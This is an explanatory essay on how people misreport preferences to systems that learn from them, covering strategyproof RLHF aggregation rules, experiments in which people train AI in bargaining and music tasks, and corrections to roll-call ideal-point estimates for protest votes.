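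If the learner knew the reported weights exactly, the median rule would be fully strategyproof under this assumption. With a finite number of comparisons, estimation errors leave some room for manipulation. With probability at least 1 − ε, a labeller's gain from lying is at most a constant times

κ √((d + log(k/ε))/n),

where κ is larger when her comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. The designers therefore need about four times as many comparisons from her to halve this limit. They also have to cover policies that an honest group would never choose, because a liar might try to steer the learner towards one of them.

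The welfare lost by using this rule is at most a constant times

√(d log(k/ε)/k) + κ* k √((d + log(k/ε))/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second comes from estimation error, and it grows with the number of labellers. If the designers double the number of labellers, they need about four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second term constant, or eight times as many in total.

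The first term shrinks only if the median of people's weights approaches the average as more people join. This holds when preferences are spread symmetrically, but not when a minority cares much more than everyone else. Suppose 80% of labellers put a weight of −1 on information about grants and 20% put a weight of 10 on it. The average is 1.2, so including the information is better overall, but the algorithm leaves it out because the median is −1, however many labellers there are.

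The median rule also protects the policy better than it protects the estimates of what people want. A strategyproof rule ensures that people can't gain by lying, but not that they lose by it, so a labeller may still overstate her weights as long as she keeps their signs. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such exaggeration doesn't worsen their bound on lost welfare. But anyone who used the fitted weights to measure how much she cares would get an inflated answer.

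### Paying for honest answers

Payments are another way around the impossibility theorem. Rawat describes proposed payment schemes that reward labellers for truthful feedback, some of which adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory. Under this mechanism, each person pays for the loss her report causes everyone else.

In the example with brevity and sources, the first labeller gained 0.25 by pretending to dislike sources, while the second lost 0.5. Under VCG, an honest first labeller would pay nothing, because the learner would choose A with or without her. If she lied, she would pay 0.5 for an answer worth 0.75 to her, which would leave her with 0.25 instead of the 0.5 she would get by being honest.

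The mechanism requires a common scale for money and rewards. Fickinger and colleagues object that it is hard to infer how much people value something from what they are willing to pay, especially when some are much richer than others. A rich labeller could honestly report a strong preference, pay the charge and get her way. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Developers usually pay labellers for their work, but under this mechanism they would have to charge some of them.

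Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, which Rawat also covers, pay labellers by comparing their answers with other people's. In peer prediction, a labeller earns more when her answer helps predict someone else's. Under the truth serum, she also predicts how others will respond, and she earns more if her own answer turns out to be more common than people expected. These payments can discourage carelessness, but they discourage manipulation only if they are worth more to a labeller than her influence over the model, which an organised group might value highly.

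Designers can also train a rule to resist lies instead of proving that it does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews voting and auction rules that researchers train from data. It describes the usual method, which is to search for the most profitable lie each participant could tell and penalise the rule for allowing it. If the search misses the best lie, the rule seems to resist lies in training but fails against a participant who finds the one it missed.

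### Limiting what a lie can achieve

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, set a more modest goal. They accept that groups may try to manipulate the model, but they limit how far any group's influence can exceed its share of the population. If 40% of people like an answer best, the model should give that answer about 40% of the time.

Pairwise comparisons don't reveal exactly how many people have a given favourite, but they do set an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is A will choose A over any rival, so the share of such people can't be larger than A's share of the vote in its worst pairing. Write uᵢ for that worst result for answer i. The model then gives answer i with probability

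uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M),

where M is the number of answers.

In the Borda example, A's worst head-to-head result is 60%, against B. B's worst is 40%, against A, and C's is 0%. The model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which matches the share of labellers who like each one best. When the two B supporters falsely rank C above A, A's share against C drops from 100% to 60%, but its worst result is still 60%, so the model gives A and B as often as before.

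Some lies do work under this rule, but the gain has a limit. If a group makes up a share w of the population and its favourite has a worst result of u when everyone is honest, no lie by the group can raise the answer's probability above

u / (u + 1 − w).

With w = 0.1 and u = 0.5, the limit is about 36% of the model's answers, which is far more than the group's 10% share of the population but still a minority. A single labeller may still have a reason to lie, so the rule isn't strategyproof in the usual sense.

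Kim and colleagues tested their approach on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under standard RLHF, a group that manipulated its reports raised its favourite film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points. With a version of their rule that leans moderately towards popular films, the gain was 0.09 points. However, RLHF's choices had broader appeal. People preferred them to a random film 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the fully proportional rule's choices. Kim and colleagues simulated the lies, so the experiment measured how much groups could gain by lying but not how often they would try.

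### When RLHF is already close to strategyproof

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found conditions under which ordinary RLHF is nearly strategyproof. They start from voting by issues, which treats each choice between two responses as a separate issue. Every labeller backs one side, and support for a side can only raise its probability. A labeller who backs the side she likes less makes that issue worse for her and gains nothing on the others. These rules avoid the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because each issue has only two sides and a person's satisfaction adds up across issues.

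Wojtowicz and colleagues then proved that pooled RLHF has the same overall effect on people's welfare as answering each question by picking a labeller at random and copying her choice. If labellers always choose the response they like better, this is voting by issues, so it is strategyproof.

This result is compatible with the finding about the Borda count because the two assume different uses of the reward model. In the Borda example, the learner picked one winner from three answers, so a lie about A against C could change whether A or B ranked higher. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model will face the same kinds of pairs it was trained on and will choose between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the rewards. Suppose the three pairs come up equally often, and a labeller's first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0 to her. Compared with tossing a coin,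 the two B supporters gain 0.47 per question if they are honest and 0.33 if they misreport A against C. The lie that made B win in the Borda example therefore leaves them worse off here than honesty would. However, the final stage of RLHF usually trains a model to favour the highest-scoring answers, which is closer to picking a winner.

The other condition is that labellers can misreport only which option they prefer, not how strongly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller whose rewards for two answers differ by 1 should pick her preferred answer 73% of the time. If she picks it every time, she seems to care much more than she does, and the pooled model moves further in her direction. In the limit where honest labellers always pick the answer they prefer, nobody can exaggerate in this way. Real labellers are less consistent, so RLHF only approaches the strategyproof rule.

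Intensity is the part of a preference that people can most easily exaggerate, but rules that remove it from the votes also ignore the people who have the most at stake. In the population where 80% mildly dislike information about grants and 20% badly need it, including the information is better on average, but copying a random labeller leaves it out four times in five. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how much welfare a randomly drawn dictator can lose in cases like this. The median rule fails on the same population.

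How much this matters depends on the population. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences in four datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars, and language model responses judged by 2,387 labellers. In each, the strategyproof rule lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, because no small group with intense preferences faced a large and nearly indifferent majority. Some people still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Because the researchers assumed the recorded choices were honest, their calculations measure the welfare lost under a strategyproof rule but not the rule's benefit.

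The guarantee also requires the designers to fix each labeller's weight in advance. If labellers can submit unlimited comparisons, someone can gain influence by answering more often, even if every answer is honest. Tay's pranksters used volume as well as extreme content. A limit on the number of comparisons per person would stop this if the designers can tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

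## How often people act strategically, and whether a learning machine changes what they do

A strategyproof rule may ignore the people with the most at stake, so it is worth using only if many people would otherwise misreport their preferences. Likewise, modelling party pressure or teaching is worth the effort only if people often act on such motives. Both decisions therefore depend on how common strategic choices are, and on whether people make them more often when they know that a machine is learning from them.

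### Voting in alphabetical order

The US Senate calls the roll alphabetically. Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby (2018), in *Backward Induction in the Wild?*, found that senators called early vote with their party's majority less often than those called late. Surnames presumably have little to do with political views, so sincere preferences are unlikely to explain the difference.

Spenkuch and colleagues think that senators who vote early free ride on those who vote later. Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark, voting in that order, all want an unpopular bill to pass, and it needs two yeas. Each gains 4 if it passes but loses 1 by voting yea, because a yea brings angry letters. Clark will vote yea only if exactly one of the others has, since only then does her vote decide the outcome. If Adams votes nay, Baker has to vote yea, because otherwise the bill will fail. Clark then supplies the other yea.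 Adams can foresee this, so she votes nay and gets 4, while her colleagues get 3. The three have identical preferences, but anyone who took the votes as sincere would conclude that Adams opposed the bill.

Game theorists call this kind of reasoning backward induction. In an early draft of the study, *Backward Induction in the Wild*, Spenkuch (2014) noted that people consistently get it wrong in laboratory experiments, so it would be striking if senators managed it during a roll call. Spenkuch and colleagues fitted a model of this reasoning to the votes and concluded that it was an important part of how senators behave. They considered and dismissed two other explanations: that senators learn from earlier votes whether a bill is good, and that someone is buying votes.

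Zelizer (2025), in *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress?*, found no sign of the same pattern in the Senate of the 113th to 117th Congresses (2013 to early 2023), the House of Representatives, or three state legislatures. Zelizer also found none in the Senate using a research design with more statistical power. If senators now hardly ever defect, the pattern would be hard to detect in the recent Senate even if it existed, but that doesn't as easily explain all of these results together. Zelizer also repeated the original analysis and found several limitations that raise doubts about its result.

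In the example, Clark votes for an unpopular bill because hers is the deciding vote. If senators behave like this, some should have cast deciding votes against their constituents' wishes. Zelizer also compared what voters wanted with how their senators voted on some prominent bills from the last twenty years, and found no such case. Senators have most to fear from their constituents on these bills, so free riding should be most tempting there. But the bills are a small part of the record, and the original pattern may have come mainly from votes that few constituents noticed.

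The remaining evidence for the claim is a correlation between surnames and party loyalty in one chamber over one period, and the analysis behind it is disputed. The dispute is hard to resolve partly because the same senators always vote early, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of voting order from anything else those senators have in common. If the Senate drew a new order by lot for each vote, researchers could compare how the same senator votes at different places in the order, and a few years of votes would probably settle the question.

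According to Zelizer, the 2018 findings were largely the only evidence that strategic roll-call voting is widespread. Without them, Poole and Rosenthal's expectation that Congress sees little of it looks more plausible. But legislators can also vote strategically for reasons unrelated to alphabetical voting order, as in protest votes, majority leaders' procedural votes, and the tactical opposition that Bräuninger and colleagues measured in Germany and Britain.

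### Strategic voters who vote for their favourite

Estimates of how common strategic voting is also depend on what one counts. Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, distinguished people who think strategically from people whose ballots differ from their sincere choice. In lecture slides with the same title, Xie defines a strategic voter as one who bases her vote on the situations in which it would be decisive, and a misaligned vote as a vote for someone other than the voter's favourite.

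Suppose a voter values a win by candidate A at 10, by B at 6 and by C at 0. Her vote matters only if two candidates are about to tie for first place. If all three possible ties are equally likely, her best vote is for A. If A is trailing, so that a tie between B and C is more than three times as likely as either other tie, her best vote is for B. She is equally strategic in both situations, but only her vote for B is misaligned.

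Kawai and Watanabe estimated from Japanese general election data that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, and that only 1.4% to 4.2% of those voters cast a misaligned vote. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends of these ranges gives misaligned votes as about 1% to 4% of the total. The estimates are ranges because the same preferences can lead to several election outcomes, and the model does not specify which one will occur. A 2010 draft by Kawai and Watanabe put the strategic share at 75.3% to 80.3% and the misaligned share of those voters at 2.4% to 5.5%. The exact figures therefore seem sensitive to the details of the estimation, but both versions found far more strategic voters than misaligned votes.

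Most of these strategic voters don't mislead a learner, because their ballots correctly show their favourites. But if a candidate drops to third place before the next election, her strategic supporters may all switch to other candidates at once, and a learner that treated every ballot as sincere would wrongly conclude that they had changed their minds about her.

The same distinction applies to people training a machine. They may know they are training it and act on that knowledge without ever choosing an option they like less.

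### Bargaining games that train an AI

Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, of Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), have used the ultimatum game to study such people. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

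In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) analysed the choices of 213 people who each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Offers of $3 or less counted as unfair. Half the rounds paired the participant with another person and half with an AI. The researchers told about half the participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded this group in every round.

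Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group. The test statistic and group sizes imply a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. The groups did not differ on fair offers, and whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

People training the AI could have rejected more offers because a fairer AI would make them better offers later. In another experiment, with about 335 people, Treiman and colleagues therefore told some participants that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group still rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.7 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.6 for people who expected to face the AI themselves, and the two training groups did not differ detectably. WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior* describes similar results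 from a version in which no participant would face the AI.

Personal gain therefore can't be the whole explanation, but participants in these games gave up very little money by acting on principle. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted unfair offers more often when more money was at stake.

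Participants also had to guess how the AI would learn. Treiman and colleagues suspect that people would punish low offers more if they were told the AI was trying to maximise its own earnings. If so, the size of the shift depends on what people believe about the learner, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Across these experiments, people changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from it. Participants could then play again after hearing that their answers would no longer train an AI, and those who had trained one the first time kept up the changed behaviour.

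Treiman and colleagues interpret this as habit formation. The behaviour fits less well with the idea that the original rejections were strategic, because someone who gives up money to teach a machine should stop when no machine is learning. Kool acknowledged to WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences. The experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and the researchers hadn't asked people about their motives.

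The persistence also makes the effect harder to measure. To find out what people would choose without a learner, a developer might switch the learning off and keep watching. But if the training period has already changed people's habits, their later choices are no longer a reliable baseline.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) sets money against fairness more sharply. In three experiments, participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. Participants rejected unfair offers even when they would make the later proposals themselves, which gave them two financial reasons to accept. Accepting a low offer paid them at once, and it also taught the AI to accept low offers from them. If the AI learned to accept $2 out of $10, for example, they could keep $8.

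Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. That is plausible, but a person could also decide after careful thought that she wants a machine that refuses unfair deals. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people train AI mainly for profit, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they deliberately act on principle. In either case, a learner that assumed the rejections showed people's ordinary preferences would overestimate how much these people care about fairness when they are not training anything.

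*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) may be the most useful of these studies for predicting ordinary behaviour, because participants could ignore the notice about training. In one experiment, they chose whether to opt into AI training and whether to read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most opted in, and most didn't read the details. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. In a follow-up, a detailed notice had about the same effect as a brief one.

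People who choose to read such a notice may already care more about fairness, so reading it may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the resulting data mix people who adjust their behaviour with people who don't, and Clinton expected this kind of mixture to distort estimates of legislators' ideal points. The result also suggests that a consent form which nearly everyone clicks through changes behaviour much less than a webcam icon shown in every round. All these experiments come from the same three researchers and use the same game, so evidence from a different task is more useful than another variation.

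### Likes, skips and private browsing

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They analysed data from 657 of them. Participants used the player in two five-minute sessions, in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. At the start, the researchers told half of them that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population.

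Before the later session, some participants were also told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. Others were told that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest were told neither. The player actually chose songs at random. This removed the feedback found on a real platform, where a listener's behaviour changes the songs she hears and those songs change her behaviour.

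Participants who thought likes mattered pressed "like" or "dislike" for an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The prospect of recommendations also added 3.6 likes or dislikes, 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song and 6.9 clicks on the other controls, and it cut the typical listening time per song by roughly a fifth. Participants who expected recommendations seem to have hurried through the songs to give more feedback instead of staying with one they enjoyed.

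Some of this may have been an attempt to please the researchers, since telling people that likes matter is close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that the prospect of recommendations changed how people used controls that nobody had mentioned. This defends the finding about recommendations well, but the finding about likes less well. They also point out that participants who heard about likes varied their listening times less, but this result was not statistically significant in their own analysis.

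Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that information about the algorithm mattered most to people who expected recommendations, as it should if people adapt to the algorithm to get better ones. They suggest that people have learned from other services that likes count for more than listening time, so those who expect recommendations press "like" more, whatever they are told about the algorithm. People who expected no recommendations may also have acted strategically out of habit.

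There is some evidence that people respond more when they have more to gain. Among frequent users of music services, the prospect of recommendations added 4.7 likes or dislikes, compared with 1.5 among infrequent users. Age made less difference than Cen and colleagues had expected. Participants over 35 also responded, but they relied less on quick skips than younger people did.

However, people who press "like" more often may still be sincere. Someone who enjoys a song may not bother to say so unless it will have an effect. In Kawai and Watanabe's terms, the experiment found plenty of strategic behaviour but didn't measure how much of it was misaligned. Even sincere likes can mislead a platform that compares algorithms. If users press "like" twice as often because they believe a new algorithm responds to it, the platform may wrongly conclude that they prefer that algorithm's songs.

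A survey at the end of the study asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them, and the answers included clearer cases of misaligned choice. One person hated the Blink-182 song that came up during the study but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Others said they avoid pressing "like" on songs they enjoy, because similar music would fill their feeds, or that they keep several accounts or browse privately. One YouTube user described giving the wrong rating to videos, whether they liked or disliked them, and leaving videos playing in an empty room to avoid being typecast.

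These habits affect a learner quite differently. The Blink-182 listener was teaching the learner, which would be right to treat the thumbs-up as a verdict on punk rather than on the song. The YouTube user was trying to make the record uninformative, so interpreting those clicks more cleverly would help much less.

Around 47% of the answers clearly described strategic behaviour, 28% described none and 25% were unclear. These figures are rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share of clear cases varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to recall or invent some. Even an exact figure would measure only how many people act strategically at least sometimes, whereas the error in a learner's estimates depends on how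 many clicks the strategic behaviour affects.

### Creators, labellers and workers

People can also respond to a learner by leaving. Alexander Staub, Christian Peukert and three colleagues studied whether people become less willing to share their work online when it is used to train AI. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, their findings raise questions about the future supply of diverse, high-quality training data. The working paper, *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, presents strategic behaviour as potentially a major influence on such data. If the creators who object most are the ones who withdraw, a learner will see only the work of people who object less, and its model of the population will be wrong even if every remaining contribution is sincere.

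In a more dramatic case outside the laboratory, Twitter pranksters corrupted Tay. Treiman and colleagues cite this as an example of people changing their behaviour when they can train an AI. It shows that a motivated group can do a lot of damage within hours, but it doesn't show what share of ordinary users would try.

Paid labellers have different incentives from any of these people. Many probably have little stake in the finished model, but they do have a stake in keeping the work. If a developer selects labellers who agree with its researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the labellers have a reason to guess what the researchers would say. Such guessing is also strategic, but it would pull labels towards the developer's opinions, whereas a labeller who wanted to steer the model would exaggerate her own.

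Workers whose recorded activity trains a system to do their jobs may have far more at stake than people in an experiment who give up half a cent to make an AI fairer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone would act to protect a salary. The ratchet effect suggests that some workers would slow down or hide their best shortcuts while the system was recording, and the system would then underestimate what they can do.

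A labelling company could settle much of this for its own labellers with a randomised experiment. It would show two groups the same pairs of answers for the same pay, telling one group that their choices will train a model and the other that their choices will only measure opinion. If the groups chose alike, developers would have good reason to think that knowing about the training doesn't distort the labels. Labellers might, for example, favour short answers to steer the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52% in how often they choose the shorter answer, the company would need about 9,800 independent comparisons in each group. In practice it would need more, because one labeller's choices tend to resemble each other.

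If the groups chose differently, the company would still have to find out why. It could tell some labellers that theirs is one of ten sets of answers and others that theirs is one of ten thousand, provided this was true. Labellers who are trying to influence the model should choose differently depending on how much influence they have, while those who are only reacting to being observed should not. The company could also let labellers ask their own questions and keep whichever answer they picked, and promise not to train on those choices. If a labeller regularly kept the longer answer for herself but chose the shorter one for training, that would be good evidence of both her preference and her strategy.

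## Whether a few strategic choices distort the estimates

Even rare misleading choices can badly distort an estimate, as happened with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat who entered the House of Representatives in 2019. She supports the Green New Deal and wants to abolish ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Yet after more than 150 roll calls in her first Congress, NOMINATE ranked her only the 29th most left-wing of the 56 new Democrats.

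In a 2019 post on Voteview, the website that publishes NOMINATE scores, the UCLA political scientist Jeffrey Lewis explained why Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had been scored as a moderate Democrat. Few votes so far had divided the Democratic left from the party's moderates, so her many votes with the left were little evidence of where she stood. On a handful of other votes, she had broken with nearly every Democrat and sided with nearly every Republican. On roll call 48, a spending bill, she was the only Democrat to vote nay, and only ten Republicans voted yea. The probability of that nay was 1.8% even from the moderate position NOMINATE had given her, and it would have been close to zero from the far left.

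The logistic formula shows how much one such vote can matter. On a party-line vote with cutpoint 0 and a slope of size 4, where the left votes yea, a Democrat at −1 votes nay with probability 1.8% and a Democrat at −2 with probability 0.03%, so a nay is 54 times as probable at −1. A yea is only very weak evidence for −2, because its probability is 98.2% at −1 and 99.97% at −2. A member at −2 who protested once would need about 220 yeas on votes like this to offset it.

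Her estimated position would have moved less in a bigger rebellion. When many left-wing members vote with the Republicans, the vote doesn't divide left from right very well, so the method fits a flatter slope. With a slope of 1, a nay would be only 2.3 times as probable at −1 as at −2. The method gives lone defections the most weight. This is usually right, and it is how NOMINATE correctly identifies a real moderate such as the Republican senator Susan Collins.

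The estimates for Ilhan Omar, Rashida Tlaib and Ayanna Pressley, who had ranked among the most left-wing newcomers, soon moved towards the middle as well. A month after the first post, Lewis traced this to votes on money for the border crisis (*Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*). In the most important vote, roll call 413, these three and Ocasio-Cortez were the only Democrats to vote with all but three of the Republicans. Lauren Underwood, another newcomer whom NOMINATE had placed on the far left, voted with her party, and her estimate stayed on the far left.

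Lewis expected the four to drift back to the left as the House held more votes that separated the party's left wing from everyone else. But Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023) noted in *Ends Against the Middle* that Ocasio-Cortez's score still put her to the right of about 90% of House Democrats after the Congress had ended.

### Adding a probability of protest

Fowler and Lewis corrected the scores by giving each member of the majority party a probability ρ of voting nay in protest, whatever she thinks of the measure. It applies only when at least 90% of her party votes yea. In that case,

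P(yea) = (1 − ρ)Λ(β(x − α))

P(nay) = ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − Λ(β(x − α))).

The usual formula holds on all other votes, and for the minority party. Because ρ differs between members, the model can distinguish Ocasio-Cortez from Barbara Lee, a Democrat who also has a very left-wing record but has cast few protest votes.

The computer alternates between judging the votes and placing the members. Suppose a member's ρ is currently 0.05, and her estimated position gives her a 0.98 chance of sincerely voting yea. If she votes nay, the probability that she was protesting is

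0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.72.

The computer then fits the ordinary voting model again, weighting each vote by the probability that it was not a protest. Her nay counts as 0.28 of a vote. Her new ρ is the average probability of protest over all the motions on which she could have protested. If there were 40 such motions and she cast three nays like this one, her new ρ is 3 × 0.72/40, or about 0.054.

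With the three nays discounted, her estimated position moves to the left, which makes a sincere nay even less likely. If her chance of a sincere yea rises to 0.99, the probability that each nay was a protest rises to 0.85 in the next round. The computer repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The votes to which ρ doesn't apply, nearly three quarters of the total, help keep this feedback from pushing the estimates to an extreme.

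The same calculation discounts a moderate's defections only slightly. If a member has only a 0.6 chance of sincerely voting yea, a nay has a 0.12 probability of being a protest. Jared Golden, for example, was the only House Democrat to oppose wider background checks on gun buyers. His other votes also put him at the right edge of the party, so the model treats his nay as sincere.

In the 117th Congress (2021 to early 2023), the standard model ranked Ocasio-Cortez and the five other members of the "Squad" between 56th and 187th from the left. The adjusted model placed all six among the seven most left-wing members of the House and hardly moved most other members. In the next Congress, a group of conservative Republicans repeatedly opposed Kevin McCarthy in the 15 ballots for Speaker. The standard model counted those votes as signs of moderation, and the adjusted model made a similar correction.

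Fowler and Lewis built the model with the Squad in mind, so its success there is a weak test. A better test is to compare its scores with scores based on campaign donations, which don't use roll-call votes. The adjusted scores correlated more strongly with the donation scores than the standard ones did in 20 of the 21 Congresses with donation scores. If the adjustment were worthless, we would expect that in about half of them. The Congresses share many members, so they aren't 21 independent tests, and donors may respond to a member's reputation as a rebel as well as to her views. Still, the improvement appears in Congresses long before the Squad arrived.

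When Fowler and Lewis added further dimensions to the standard model, neither the first dimension nor any combination of dimensions reproduced the adjusted scores. This is evidence against the objection that the protests reflect a second policy dimension, on which these members sincerely disagree with their party. The choice of a 90% threshold also matters little, since any threshold from 70% to 95% led to much the same conclusions.

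### Rare protests with uneven effects

Between 1889 and 2022, a protest was possible on 27.4% of bills, and about three members protested on each of those. That averages 0.8 protests per bill, or fewer than one in 500 votes in a chamber that now has 435 members. Fowler and Lewis found only two votes in that period where protests changed the outcome.

The damage to the estimates doesn't track the number of protests. Protests were most common from about 1933 to 1944. They were less common than usual in the recent Congresses in which the Squad belonged to the majority, yet the standard scores for those Congresses are among the worst. In most Congresses, the standard and adjusted scores of majority-party members have a correlation close to 1, so ignoring protests would do little harm.

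The largest discrepancy is in the 58th Congress (1903 to 1905), where the correlation is only 0.80. Edward Vreeland, a Republican from New York, moves from the 95th most conservative member to the second. Joseph Cannon had just become Speaker and was gathering unprecedented powers, which could have provoked protests. But Vreeland later became an ally of Cannon, and Fowler and Lewis allow that something else may explain his votes. The model labels any unexpected nay of the right kind a protest, and there is less outside evidence for that label here than in Ocasio-Cortez's case.

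Fowler and Lewis consider the differences modest for most uses of the scores. Their adjustment makes Congress look more polarised and the electoral penalty for extreme views larger, which strengthens the existing findings on both. Researchers can probably use the standard scores to judge whether the parties have moved apart, but they can't use them to learn what Ocasio-Cortez thinks.

### Opposition from both ends

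Duck-Mayr and Montgomery corrected the scores without assuming that anyone was protesting. They used a model, developed by psychologists for questionnaires, in which people at both ends of the scale can reject the same proposal for opposite reasons. In early 2019, for instance, Republicans opposed a bill to avert a government shutdown because it didn't fund a border wall, and left-wing Democrats opposed it because it didn't cut enough from detention centres.

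Each proposal has a position δ, and a member's support falls with her distance from it in either direction. Write d for x − δ. The model gives a weight to each of four hidden responses:

| Response | Weight |
|---|---|
| nay, from the left of the proposal | 1 |
| yea, from the left | e^(a(d − τ)) |
| yea, from the right | e^(a(2d − τ)) |
| nay, from the right | e^(3ad) |

Here a measures how sharply the proposal divides people, and τ sets how far its support extends. The probability of a yea is the sum of the two yea weights divided by the sum of all four. With a = 2 and τ = −1, a member at the proposal's own position has an 88% probability of voting yea. The probability is 53% one unit away on either side and 12% two units away. If δ lies far outside the members' range, all the members fall on one side of the curve, and the model behaves like the standard one. When Duck-Mayr and Montgomery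 simulated votes that followed the standard model exactly, the two models' estimates correlated at 0.999.

The model, applied to 846 roll calls in the 116th House, placed Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley and Tlaib at the far left. It also moved other prominent progressives, including Pramila Jayapal and Ro Khanna, well to the left of their standard scores. Nearly 17% of the roll calls showed opposition from both ends. This is compatible with Fowler and Lewis's figure of one protest in 500 votes, because a few members are enough to produce the pattern and they needn't be insincere. Supreme Court justices produce it too. In a 2015 tax case, Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented because they thought the constitutional doctrine didn't exist, while Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan accepted the doctrine but thought the majority had applied it too strictly.

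The two repairs differ in how they treat members with similar views. Under Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model, a member's probability of voting nay depends only on her position and the bill, so Lee and Ocasio-Cortez should behave alike if they hold the same views. Fowler and Lewis's model allows one to protest while the other does not. When Fowler and Lewis compared the two models in ten Congresses, their scores were closer to the donation scores in seven. If the two models were equally good, theirs would come out ahead in seven or more Congresses about one time in six, so this is only weak evidence for their version.

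British MPs offer a different kind of evidence, because the same people switch sides of the House when the government changes. Slapin, Kirkland and colleagues studied the changes of government in 1997 and 2010 in *Ideology, Grandstanding, and Strategic Party Disloyalty in British Parliament* (2017). MPs who belonged to groups at the ideological edge of their party, such as Labour's Socialist Campaign Group, rebelled about 2.5 times as often when their party governed as in opposition. Other MPs' rebellion rates hardly changed. Philip Hollobone, on the right of the Conservative party, rebelled in 4.3% of votes when Labour was in power and in 19.9% during David Cameron's first term.

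Slapin and colleagues argue that a rebel in the governing party can complain that a bill doesn't go far enough, while a rebel in the opposition seems to be helping the government. Rebels also explained themselves more when their party governed, which fits the idea that they were addressing an audience. In the later of the two periods, if Labour was in opposition, a typical rebellious Labour MP made just under 5% of her speeches in debates on votes where she rebelled. If Labour was in power, she made nearly 15% of her speeches in such debates.

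Rebellions made up less than 1% of all votes but were spread very unevenly among MPs. Between 2005 and 2010, the median Labour MP rebelled twice, while the most rebellious did so 233 times. Strategic choices clustered like this can't average out across members. A model that treated them as sincere would also infer that the extreme wing of each party had changed its views whenever the government changed.

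Some rebels voted sincerely rather than to grandstand. Labour MPs who voted against Tony Blair's welfare cuts may have preferred the existing benefits, and they were more likely to rebel if many of their constituents received them. Spirling and McLean thought that government rebels were mostly sincere and that the opposition voted strategically. In both accounts, government rebels and the opposition vote together and the standard method misplaces some MPs, but the accounts differ on whose votes need correcting.

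### Raters who can read the rules

Members of Congress who protest presumably don't do it to change their NOMINATE scores. On Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, people may rate precisely to change a score. Users write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain, the core of the system predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

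μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n,

where μ is the overall average, i_u is the user's leniency, f_u is her viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. What remains is i_n, the note's general helpfulness. X normally publishes a note only if i_n is above 0.40.

This is nearly the legislators' formula, β(x − α), which expands to βx − βα. The term f_u corresponds to the ideal point x, f_n to the slope β, and i_n to −βα. Political scientists mostly want the ideal points, while X is interested in the part that ideal points can't explain.

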